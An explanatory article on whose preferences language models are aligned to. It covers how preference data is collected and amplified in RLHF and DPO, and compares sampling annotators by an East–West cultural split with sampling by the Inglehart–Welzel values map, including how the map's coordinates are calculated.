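# Whose preferences a model is aligned to: sampling human preference data by a continuous map of cultural values or by an East–West split

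## How do human preferences get into a model, and whose have been collected?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a vast quantity of writing, which makes it fluent but poor at following requests. They then tune it into an assistant, partly by using human preferences. People called annotators read two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. A project may have from a few dozen to a few thousand annotators, while the finished model may answer users almost anywhere. The annotators' tastes, and to some degree their moral and religious outlook, therefore influence the answers given to many people who had no say in choosing them.

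Choosing annotators is therefore a sampling problem, which requires some description of how people differ. One familiar description divides the world's cultures into East and West. Another uses international surveys to place each country on continuous scales. The best-known example of this second kind is the Inglehart–Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One of its axes runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. How much the choice of description matters depends on how training uses annotators' answers.

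### From a choice to a trained model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a user who types "I'm struggling with a loss." A model might write two responses, one about the strength the user may draw from faith and another that says healing takes time and leaves religion out. An annotator reads both and picks one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form one record, and many thousands of these records make up a preference dataset.

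The older way of using them goes through a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt together with a response and returns a single number. Its training adjusts these scores until the gap between two responses predicts how often people choose one over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 for A predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts about 88%. The language model then writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant built this way.

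Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and defines a response's score as a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the copy. Training then pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's, using the same formula.

In their standard form, both methods ignore who made each choice, and as a result they tend to give a majority more than its share. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer the religious response and 40 the secular one. The score gap that best fits these choices is ln(60/40), about 0.41. If the starting model writes the two responses equally often and the penalty strength is 0.1, the model that best trades score against penalty favours the religious response by 1.5 to the tenth power, or roughly 58 to 1.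 A 60–40 split among annotators thus becomes 98–2 in the model, although real training runs may not reach that optimum.

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested for this effect under controlled conditions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0 to 100% of the examples. They tuned three models of seven to eight billion parameters using five sequences of methods. On questions covered in training, all five sequences left the models leaning further towards the larger group than the data did. The lean carried over more weakly to other questions. The 60–40 arithmetic cannot be the whole cause, because supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers and involves no comparisons,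 also amplified the majority. Having the models reason before answering brought their answers back close to the proportions in the data.

### People, prompts and candidate responses

The designer of a preference dataset samples people, prompts and candidate responses. PRISM, a 2024 dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, is a good example because its designers made all of these decisions openly. They recruited participants on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The UK and US samples had about 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies covered other countries. Participants wrote the prompts themselves. The designers asked each participant for two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models from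 a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Changing the prompts changed which models people liked. The open model zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and badly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the reverse. The rankings also depended on who was counted. Palm-2 fell four places when only US participants were included, and mistral-7b rose seven among participants from Africa. These regional results are uncertain because PRISM has only 118 participants born in Africa and 60 born in Asia, and the order of the top ten models varied between random samples of 100 people.

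Recruiting different annotators cannot reveal preferences that the candidate responses give them no way to express. If both answers to the grieving user leave out religion, a devout annotator cannot express a preference for it. Zhang and colleagues find that models' default answers often lack that kind of variety.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the choice of participants affects whom the selected model suits. They drew small groups from the census-matched US sample, let each group select its favourite model by average rating, and checked how well that model suited other participants. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of a hundred to select a model that people liked less. Groups of a hundred men selected models that suited the whole population less well than those selected by a hundred representative people. Groups of a hundred white participants selected models that did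 slightly better than the representative groups' choices on the population average but left non-white participants worse off, which the average alone would not show. No model suited most people, and the most popular one won only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

Besides choosing whom to recruit, designers must decide how much each person's answers count. Bai and colleagues gave every comparison equal weight, so workers who supplied more comparisons had more influence. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each. A designer could instead give each person or each country the same total weight, or weight countries by population. PRISM notes that later users can reduce its large British and American samples. But weighting only changes the influence of people already in the data, so it can't add the views of people living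 in India or China, where PRISM had no participants. Seven participants lived in South Korea, and weighting them heavily enough to represent some 50 million people would mostly magnify their individual quirks.

### Who the annotators were

Bai and colleagues collected the Anthropic data from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and more workers on Upwork, both online marketplaces for freelance tasks. They had also tried Mechanical Turk's international workers but judged the quality of their work considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

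Zhang and colleagues' figure of 115 annotators for this dataset is a count of survey replies. Bai and colleagues sent their workers a demographic questionnaire, which was answered by 115 "general" workers and 28 "select" workers, who received the high-priority tasks. The general workers mostly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. A companion paper from Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), reports 324 US workers on that job, of whom 115 completed the survey. Well over 115 people therefore contributed, though the preferences of far fewer than 115 dominated the data. Of the 115, 94 described themselves as white. Even with so narrow a pool, workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on the better response only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

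Early preference data came from non-Westerners as well as Westerners. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from the same year, used 40 annotators. Among those with a known country, 22% were in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the United States, according to a comparison in the appendices of *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). These percentages are based on fewer than twenty people.

PRISM was much larger, with 1,500 participants, 1,396 of whom talked to the models. Descriptions of it usually mention 75 countries, but those are countries of birth; the participants lived in 38. The United States had 386 of them and the United Kingdom 340, together 48% of the sample. In Asia outside the Middle East, eleven participants lived in Japan and seven in South Korea. All 61 participants in the Middle East lived in Israel, and all but two of the 88 in Africa lived in South Africa. Half the sample (762)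 reported no religion, while 31 participants were Muslim and five were Hindu. Participants had to be fluent in English, and about 99% of the text is in English.

Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset has more annotators and far more linguistic variety than PRISM, but none of its five countries is in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East.

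There is some evidence that tuning on a broad pool of preferences benefits the people in it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later for blind conversations with several models. Participants preferred a Llama model tuned by DPO on PRISM's pooled choices to the same model without that tuning, and adapting it further to each individual's past choices added little. The experiment included no model tuned on an equally large but narrow sample, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the variety of people in the pool. Part of the gain may have come from traits that the tuning amplified and participants rewarded, such as flattery and length.

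### From annotators to a model's opinions

A lopsided sample of preferences does not by itself show that the resulting model is lopsided. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at successive stages of tuning. To compare opinions, they used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how close each model's distribution of answers was to each country's. Before tuning, Llama 2 was closer to Nigeria than to the United States by 2.5 percentage points, but the chat version was closer to the United States by 3.5. The American lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and over China from 1.4 to 3.1. The United States' position relative to Germany, Australia and Brazil changed little.

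Their other tests gave mixed results. On transcripts of a word-guessing game, the gap in accuracy between American, Indian and Nigerian English grew from about 1 point to as much as 17, even though the Mistral-based models improved on all three. Reading comprehension improved in most of nine languages, apparently helped by foreign-language text in training data that was supposed to be English.

This is a solid picture of the open models of 2023, but we can learn little from it about annotators. Three of the four chat models in the study learned from the preferences of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from people's preferences, and its developer, Meta, never released that dataset. Much of the change also happened before the models were trained on any preferences. In the dialect test, supervised fine-tuning produced most of the gap, and preference tuning had a much smaller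 effect. Ryan and colleagues also examined one reward model whose ranking of countries closely tracked American opinion polls, and found that the language model tuned with it had not picked up the ranking.

A later study, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), partly explains this. It tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout tuning. Supervised fine-tuning set those stances, often within the first tenth of the run. Preference tuning on a standard dataset then moved them less, because the chosen and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values. Even so, one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points. When the researchers built response pairs that clearly differed in values, preference tuning could reshape a model's stance, to a degree that depended on the algorithm.

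Reward models add their own distortions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that they match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that instructing them to favour a particular group's views does not fix the mismatch.

Liu and colleagues found that tuning on balanced data does not always produce a balanced model. They took models that already leaned towards one party and tuned them again on evenly mixed data. Supervised fine-tuning removed the lean, but DPO left it largely in place, and strongly partisan models returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the new examples came from the opposing side. The study used American groups and multiple-choice answers, so the exact proportions may not apply to cultures and free text. Still, a designer who starts with a model that leans one way may have to over-represent the other side, through sampling or weighting,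 which requires first defining the sides.

Suppose the prompts touch on values, the candidate responses express different values, and the budget covers three thousand people. Dividing the places equally among the world's countries would give each about fifteen, while dividing them by population would give more than a third to India and China. An East–West split and a map of values give different answers about who is missing, so the designer has to decide which description of the world to use when choosing participants.

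## Where does the East–West split come from, and what does it leave out?

People have divided the world into East and West for centuries, but the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama gave the idea a precise form in their 1991 article *Culture and the Self*. They argued that Western cultures are unusual in encouraging an independent self, which is stable and separate from its surroundings. Most other cultures, they thought, encourage an interdependent self, which is bound up with other people and changes with the situation. People with an independent self try to be unique and act on personal goals, while people with an interdependent self try to fit in and keep the peace. If this is right, a user deciding whether to take a job abroad against a parent's wishes might want different advice in Chicago and in Osaka.

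The contrast became popular because researchers could use it to make predictions. Psychologists used it to explain differences in thinking style, self-esteem, social anxiety and generosity, and neuroscientists looked for matching differences in brain activity. But *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy* (Vignoles, Owe and colleagues, 2016) points out that most of the research compared North Americans with East Asians. Markus and Kitayama had also made claims about South Asia, Africa and South America, and hardly anyone had checked those claims.

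In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan complained that psychologists were drawing conclusions about all of humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. People in these societies are often outliers in international comparisons. Jeffrey Arnett had found in 2008 that 68% of the samples in leading psychology journals came from the United States.

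Many researchers responded to that argument by adding one convenient "non-WEIRD" group, though the argument does not require the rest of the world to be alike. The group usually came from East Asia, where universities are well funded and collaborators are easy to find. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons* (Krys, de Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1.5 million scientific abstracts and the coverage of 60 large cross-cultural projects. Confucian societies dominated the non-WEIRD part of the record, while Central Asia, Middle Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific Islands were almost absent. Researchers then tended to generalise from Confucian samples to everyone outside the West. *Outside the “Cultural Binary”* (Krys, Vignoles and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of China and Mexico, which psychologists commonly assume to share a collectivist outlook and an interdependent sense of self.

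### Why the questionnaires kept failing

Reviews of questionnaire studies have repeatedly failed to find the expected pattern of more independent selves in Western samples than in East Asian ones. The standard questionnaire, which Theodore Singelis published in 1994, has one set of statements about independence and another about interdependence, and people mark how much they agree with each statement.

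Part of the trouble is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, which is stronger in some countries than in others. For example, if the true averages for independence on a seven-point scale are 5 in country A and 4 in country B, but acquiescence raises every score in B by a point, both countries score 5 and the difference disappears. If the true averages for interdependence are 4 in A and 5 in B, the measured scores are 4 and 6, which doubles the difference. Reversed statements help because someone who agrees with everything will endorse both "I like being different" and "being different makes me uncomfortable", and the two answers cancel. The usual scales had few or no reversed statements. Acquiescence may also explain why independence and interdependence looked like unrelated traits instead of opposites, since people who agree with everything score high on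 both.

Psychologists had other explanations too. People may judge themselves against their neighbours, so a fairly reserved person in a very reserved town reports being outspoken. Kitayama and colleagues suggested in 2009 that direct questions might never capture the difference, and gave students in four countries five indirect tasks instead. Americans scored as the most independent and Japanese as the most interdependent, with two European samples in between, but a person's result on one task did not predict their result on another. Four countries are also too few to establish a worldwide dimension. Vignoles and colleagues also object that a theory cannot be refuted if its supporters blame the questionnaire whenever the results disappoint. They suspected that the scales combined several traits that do not belong together.

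### Seven ways of being independent

To find out, they wrote a pool of 62 statements with many reversed items and gave it to students, mostly in secondary schools, in 16 nations. The analysis used the 2,924 students who answered everything. The researchers subtracted each student's average answer from all of that student's answers, which removes the effect of habitual agreement, and then looked for statements that people tended to answer alike. Seven groupings emerged, and each set a way of being independent against a way of being interdependent:

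- defining oneself: difference from others, or similarity to them
- experiencing oneself: self-containment, or connection to others (feeling a relative's sadness as one's own)
- making decisions: self-direction, or receptiveness to influence
- looking after oneself: self-reliance, or dependence on others
- moving between situations: consistency, or variability
- communicating: self-expression, or harmony
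- handling conflicts of interest: self-interest, or commitment to others

A person has to trade one side of each pair against the other, but the pairs don't constrain each other, so the same person can be both fiercely self-reliant and devoted to family.

The statistics also allowed two, five or ten groupings, but the researchers chose seven because it was the easiest to interpret. Together the seven captured 28% of the variation in the answers. Study 1 had no participants from North America or East Asia, the two regions at the centre of the original theory.

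Study 2 filled that gap by surveying 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Participants rated how well reworded statements described them, and the instructions encouraged them to compare the statements with one another rather than themselves with other people. The statistical model estimated acquiescence separately. On an index where 1 means a perfect fit, the seven-dimension model scored 0.92, compared with 0.51 for a one-dimension model and 0.52 for the traditional two-dimension model.

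The researchers then tested the idea behind the split, that cultures lie on one line from independent to interdependent. If they do, groups that score high on one kind of independence should score high on the others. But nine of the 21 correlations between the seven dimensions were negative. The strongest of these, −0.89, was between self-containment and self-reliance. Groups whose members felt more separate from their families were generally more inclined to depend on other people.

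Vignoles and colleagues sorted the groups into six broad regions and compared each region with the average of all six. The table lists the leanings that stood out, with weaker ones in brackets.

| Region | Towards independence | Towards interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Western | difference, self-direction, self-expression | commitment to others |
| Latin American | difference, self-expression, consistency, self-interest | none |
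| Southern and Eastern Asian | none | similarity, harmony, variability (dependence on others, commitment to others) |
| Middle Eastern | self-reliance (consistency) | connection to others, harmony |
| Sub-Saharan African | self-interest, self-containment | similarity, dependence on others |
| Eastern European | (self-reliance) | commitment to others |

The Asian row is much as Markus and Kitayama would have predicted, and the Western row partly is. The other rows do not fit their account. Latin American samples were at least as independent as Western ones on six of the seven dimensions, although psychologists usually class the region as collectivist. Middle Eastern samples combined strong self-reliance with by far the closest ties to family, 2.4 standard deviations from the average. African samples stressed similarity and dependence on others, as earlier writers had said, but also put the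 most weight on self-interest. The researchers read this as an adaptation to hard living conditions.

Even between North America and East Asia, the result depends on which country represents the East. The only non-Hispanic sample from the United States, in Colorado, scored higher than the Beijing sample on difference, self-containment, self-direction, consistency and self-expression. That is close to the textbook pattern, though Colorado also showed more commitment to others. But the two Japanese samples ranked first and third of all 55 groups for self-direction, and second and third for self-containment, far above Colorado on both. They also had some of the lowest scores for consistency and self-reliance, which does fit the theory. A researcher comparing Americans with Japanese could therefore confirm or refute the 1991 theory, depending on which questions they chose.

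These rankings need some caution because the Colorado sample had only 92 people, recruited through the social networks of students and researchers, and most of the other samples were also convenience samples. The team discarded nine further samples because of duplicated records. The statements came from earlier writing on independence and interdependence, so they leave out other differences, such as attitudes to hierarchy. They also measure how people see themselves, which may be a poor predictor of which of two chatbot answers they would choose. Still, the theory that cultures worldwide fall along a single line failed this test, even though the test was built entirely from the theory's own terms.

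A society's level of economic development and its religious heritage predicted its profile fairly well. Groups in more developed countries scored higher on difference, self-direction, self-reliance and self-expression, but also on commitment to others, so development did not simply make people more independent. Groups with a Catholic heritage stressed difference and self-expression, groups with a Muslim heritage stressed similarity and harmony, and both stressed consistency. Wealth and religious history also matter a great deal to the Inglehart–Welzel map.

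### The split in AI research

AI researchers have adopted the two-way design and its blind spots. In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai, An and colleagues (2025) started from clinical evidence that depressed patients in Western countries tend to stress sadness and loss of interest, while many in East Asia report fatigue or pain. They told five models to answer as a depressed person from one of six countries and choose from 14 symptoms, five of them bodily. They averaged the American, Canadian and Australian answers into a Western score and the Japanese, Chinese and Indian answers into an Eastern one, then checked whether the Eastern answers included more bodily symptoms. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and settings matched the clinical pattern.

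Averaging three countries into one regional score can hide differences between them. Suppose a model's Chinese patients complain of pain far more often than its American ones, while its Indian patients do so far less. Its Eastern score could equal its Western score, making it look the same as a model that ignored nationality. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping may overlook variation within regions, and say they kept it to compare their results with earlier clinical studies. Those studies mostly compared one Asian population with one Western population, so they offer no benchmark for patients in Nigeria or Peru.

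A single scale from collectivist to individualist can cause similar problems, even when a study covers more countries. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to advise users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a clash between career and parents. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The study compared these ratings with answers from the World Values Survey, which asks nationally representative samples in dozens of countries the same questions, after rescaling the answers to run from 1 to 5. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and for Nigeria the gap was 1.85.

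Japan was the exception. It had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries (4.07, ahead of the United States at 3.52), but the models gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than that score implied. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models repeat an outdated stereotype of Japan. That may be right, but Japan's high score comes partly from low religiosity and acceptance of divorce. A secular country where people still work hard to fit in could get the same score, because a single scale cannot separate secular attitudes from independence. The size of the gaps is also uncertain, because a 3 from a model rating advice may not mean the same as a 3 calculated from survey answers.

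Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, also begin from a contrast between Eastern and Western societies, but they scored countries separately. They gave eight models a 24-question survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores a culture on six dimensions, and compared the results with those of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models came out closest to the United States. When the prompt asked for French answers, all eight came out closer to the United States than to France. Pooling the two countries as "the West" would have hidden this result. The study includes no country from Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa, so "closest to the United States" only means closest among these six.

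Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tested how much the Western label explains by itself. They asked GPT-3.5 Instruct, an old OpenAI model, 47 World Values Survey questions and measured how far its answers were from those of people in 64 countries. The model's answers were closer to those of Western countries on average. But when they considered schooling, industry, income and political rights alongside the label, national income was the strongest predictor, and the label was only just statistically significant. When they told the model which country to answer for, it matched a cluster containing Russia and the main East Asian countries about as well as the cluster containing the United States. A study that used East Asians to represent everyone outside the West would have missed the populations the model matched worst.

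Researchers also draw the line in different places. Qi and colleagues, following a classification by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, count the Philippines as Western, while Vignoles and colleagues place it in Southern and Eastern Asia. Vignoles and colleagues also class eastern Germany as Eastern European rather than Western. Who counts toward a quota for "Western annotators" would therefore depend on whose list the designer used.

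### What the split is good for

Using two groups is attractive mainly because it costs less. If a designer randomly chooses three thousand annotators and divides them into two groups of 1,500, the margin of error for the share of each group that prefers a given answer is about 2.5 percentage points. With fifty groups of sixty, it is nearly 13 points. Two groups also require fewer translations and local partners.

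The contrast is also real for some populations. According to *Culture and Business* (2020), a review of cultural psychology for business researchers, studies broadly agree that Chinese, Japanese and Korean participants tend to be more collectivist and interdependent than North Americans, West Europeans and Australians. *Not All Forms of Independence Are Created Equal* (2021) criticises the division as an oversimplification but still grants it "great empirical utility".

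Comparing Western with non-Western populations also helped researchers notice that many models lean towards American views when nobody tells them where the user lives. One well-chosen comparison can reveal such a lean, but recruiting annotators this way is harder because the categories determine who takes part. A designer could fill a quota of 1,500 Westerners and 1,500 non-Westerners entirely with Americans and Japanese. Recruiting more widely within the non-Western half would help, but treating that half as one group would still hide the differences within it. In the data from Vignoles and colleagues, Latin American samples are 1.07 standard deviations above the average for self-expression and Middle Eastern samples are 0.81 below it. An equal mix of the two would average 0.13 above, a mild preference for speaking one's mind that is typical of neither region.

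## How does the Inglehart–Welzel map place a country?

The Inglehart–Welzel map gives each country two numbers instead of a group label. The horizontal coordinate is the country's average on survival versus self-expression values, and the vertical coordinate is its average on traditional versus secular-rational values. With two axes, a country like Japan can score as very secular without scoring as very individualistic. Someone recruiting annotators could use the coordinates to see how far apart two countries are and which parts of the map a sample misses, as long as the coordinates measure what the axis labels suggest.

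*Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) ties the axes to two stages of economic development. When people leave farms for factories, religion loses much of its authority, but factory work requires discipline and conformity. Secular-rational values therefore rise quickly and self-expression values slowly. When services replace industry, people become more secure and better educated, work more independently, and value making their own choices more.

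Their data fit this account fairly well. Across countries, the share of workers in industry correlates at 0.61 with secular-rational values, and the share in services at 0.73 with self-expression values (1 would be a perfect correlation). All the high-income countries on their map of 80 societies are towards the upper right. History also affects a country's position. Countries that lived under communism score low on self-expression for their level of development, and the United States is much more religious and patriotic than most other rich countries.

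### The surveys

The answers come from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, and the European Values Study. The two programmes share a core of questions, and researchers merge their data into the Integrated Values Survey (IVS). According to the European Values Study, the IVS contains 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories between 1981 and 2022. The latest complete round, from 2017 to 2022, has 102 surveys and more than 156,000 respondents, or about 1,500 per survey. Weights correct for groups that are over- or under-represented in each national sample.

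When a survey lacked one of the questions that the map needs, Inglehart and Welzel usually used the answers from another survey of the same country. Bangladesh's 1995 survey, for instance, had no question about homosexuality, so they used the answers from 2000. In fewer than 1% of cases they had no such survey, so they ranked all countries on a closely related question and gave the country the average score of the countries just above and below it.

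Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from surveys conducted between 2005 and 2022 to place AI models on it. They excluded countries whose data lacked one of the questions, which left 107 of the 112 countries. The five excluded countries, Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, all have Muslim majorities. A designer who chose annotators' countries from this version of the map would not see that these populations were missing.

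### The ten questions

Inglehart's first map, published in 1997, used 22 variables from 43 societies. Later versions use ten, because a country missing data on even one variable drops out of the analysis. Inglehart and Welzel picked questions that every wave of the survey had asked in the same form. They say these are not necessarily the most sensitive indicators, but each five-question axis correlates at 0.95 or more with the eleven-variable axis it replaced.

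The table below describes the questions, using the answer codes in the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*. The last two columns give Inglehart and Welzel's loadings, which are the correlations between each question and its axis. One column is calculated across country averages and the other across individual people.

| Question | Possible answers | Loading, countries | Loading, individuals |
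|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional versus secular-rational** | | | |
| Importance of God | 1 to 10 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Autonomy index | −2 to +2 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| National pride | four levels | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority | good, don't mind, bad | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| **Survival versus self-expression** | | | |
| Post-materialism index | 1 to 3 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
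| Happiness | four levels | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Signing a petition | have done, might do, never would | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Trust in most people | yes or no | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Two of the ten indicators are small indices. For the autonomy index, people choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home. They gain a point each for independence and determination, and lose a point each for religious faith and obedience. For the post-materialism index, people pick the two most important of four national goals. Someone who picks order and stable prices scores 1, someone who picks free speech and more say in government scores 3, and someone who picks one from each pair scores 2.

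Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the axis explains. For country averages, that share is 83% for the importance of God but only 21% for trust. The map would therefore be little help to a designer who mainly wanted annotators with different levels of trust.

### From answers to coordinates

Happiness has four possible answers and abortion ten, so the calculation begins by standardising each question:

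z = (answer − average answer) / standard deviation

A z of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average, whatever the original scale.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten standardised answers that varies most, and a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Varimax rotation takes these two sums as axes and turns them together until each question loads heavily on one and lightly on the other. This makes the axes easier to name without changing how much variation they capture as a pair. Inglehart and Welzel also tried a rotation that allows the axes to be correlated, and got basically similar results.

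Tao and colleagues, who followed the World Values Survey's published procedure, did all this with individual respondents. Each person received two scores, PC1 for survival versus self-expression and PC2 for traditional versus secular-rational values. (In Inglehart and Welzel's country-level analysis the order is reversed, so their "first factor" is the map's vertical axis.) They then converted the scores to map units:

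x = 1.81·PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61·PC2 − 0.01

The horizontal coordinate is x and the vertical one is y. The multipliers set how many map units correspond to one standard deviation among respondents, and the added constants shift everyone by the same amount. A person with average answers to everything has a PC1 and PC2 of 0 and is placed at (0.38, −0.01). Tao and colleagues averaged the coordinates of everyone in each national survey, then averaged the surveys for each country, so the position of a country with surveys in 2006, 2012 and 2018 is the average of all three.

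In a more recent replication, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) reversed the order. They averaged each country's answers first, then standardised those averages, extracted the components from 88 countries with complete data, and applied the same constants. Country averages differ much less than individual people do, so one standard deviation among countries is a smaller difference in opinion than one among respondents. Multiplying by 1.81 in both versions would therefore spread countries further apart in Nguyen and Ahmad's than in Tao and colleagues'. Coordinates and distances from the two versions are not interchangeable, even though the formulas look identical.

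### A worked example

In an invented example, the average answer on the importance of God is 7 among all respondents, with a standard deviation of 3, and one imaginary country's average is 5.2. The country's standardised average is (5.2 − 7) / 3 = −0.6. High scores on the vertical axis mean secular-rational values, so the sign flips to +0.6. The other four questions on this axis, with their signs adjusted in the same way, give 0.5 for the autonomy index, 0.4 for abortion, 0.3 for national pride and 0 for authority.

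The exact calculation uses all ten questions for both axes. A good approximation uses only the five main ones, multiplies each by its individual-level loading, and divides by the sum of the squared loadings to keep the score on a standard scale:

PC2 ≈ (0.70 × 0.6 + 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.61 × 0.4 + 0.60 × 0.3 + 0.51 × 0) / 1.85 = 0.62

For the horizontal axis, suppose the country scores 0.3 on post-materialism, −0.2 on happiness, 0.5 on accepting homosexuality, 0.4 on petitions and −0.1 on trust:

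PC1 ≈ (0.59 × 0.3 − 0.59 × 0.2 + 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.4 − 0.44 × 0.1) / 1.52 = 0.34

Rescaling gives x = 1.81 × 0.34 + 0.38 = 1.00 and y = 1.61 × 0.62 − 0.01 = 0.99, which puts the country in the upper right of the map.

It reaches this position on the map even though its people are slightly less happy and less trusting than average, because their tolerance and political activity outweigh this. Another country could reach the same point with happy, trusting people who rarely sign petitions and are less accepting of homosexuality. People in two countries that are close together on the map may therefore disagree about a particular prompt. Inglehart and Welzel mention a real pair of unlikely neighbours, Japan and East Germany. Both were secular, fairly wealthy and industrial, but Japan has a Confucian heritage and East Germany a Protestant one.

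### What the 70% refers to

In Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 analysis, the map's two dimensions explain 71% of the variation between national averages on the ten questions in the table. The traditional versus secular-rational axis explains 46%, and the survival versus self-expression axis explains 25%. Descriptions of the map often report this as more than 70% of the variation between cultures. The analysis covered more than 200 surveys in 78 societies, so the same country could appear up to four times.

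When the analysis uses individuals, the two components account for much less of the variation in answers to the same ten questions, 26% and 13%, or 39% in total, and every loading is lower. Tao and colleagues also got 39% with newer data. A position on the map therefore does not capture most of the differences between people's answers, even on the questions chosen to build it. Two components would capture about 20% if the ten questions were completely unrelated.

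Averaging explains much of the gap. People misunderstand questions, answer carelessly or have unusual combinations of opinions, and most of this cancels out in a national average. If random error in one person's answer on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in the average of 1,000 people has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. The shared national pattern remains, and it is much more regular than individual opinions.

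The selection of questions also raises the figure, because Inglehart and Welzel chose the ten from variables that already followed the two dimensions. They say they could have raised it further with five questions about religion for the vertical axis, but wanted to cover more topics. An analysis of a much wider set of questions, in the 43 societies surveyed around 1990, found that the two dimensions accounted for over half the variation between countries. That lower figure and the axes' correlations with questions outside the ten are better evidence that the map describes culture in general. For example, survival values correlate with agreement that men make better political leaders (0.86), and traditional values correlate with belief in heaven (0.88).

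Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, justify using national averages by arguing that values differ far more between countries than between groups within a country. For example, university graduates in China have quite different values from graduates in Japan. They draw an oval on their map to show the average standard deviation within a country, and say it covers a tiny fraction of the map.

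The rescaling formula implies a much larger spread. If PC1 has a standard deviation of 1 among all respondents, as such scores normally do, respondents have a standard deviation of 1.81 map units on the horizontal axis. If country averages have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the standard deviation within a typical country would be √(1.81² − 1²), or about 1.5 units, on a map whose horizontal axis runs roughly from −2 to 2. Inglehart and Welzel may have measured the oval on a different scale. But on the scale that recent replications use, people from the same country can easily be as far apart as the averages of two very different countries.

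### Drawing the zones

Published versions of the map group the countries into cultural zones, such as Confucian, Latin American and Protestant Europe. Inglehart and Welzel drew these zones by hand, not by calculation, using the civilisations Samuel Huntington described in 1996 as a guide. They call the countries' positions objective but the boundaries subjective. Two people could easily draw different boundaries around the same points. The positions also depend on choices about questions, missing data and scaling, but anyone who makes the same choices will get the same positions.

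Inglehart and Welzel give examples of countries that could fit in more than one group. Britain is in the English-speaking zone but would fit almost as well in Protestant Europe. Spain and Portugal could join Latin America in a Hispanic zone. The Philippines, which Qi and colleagues counted as Western, could also join Latin America, because both have a history of Spanish rule and Catholicism. China belongs to the Confucian zone but also lies within a broad band of countries with a communist past.

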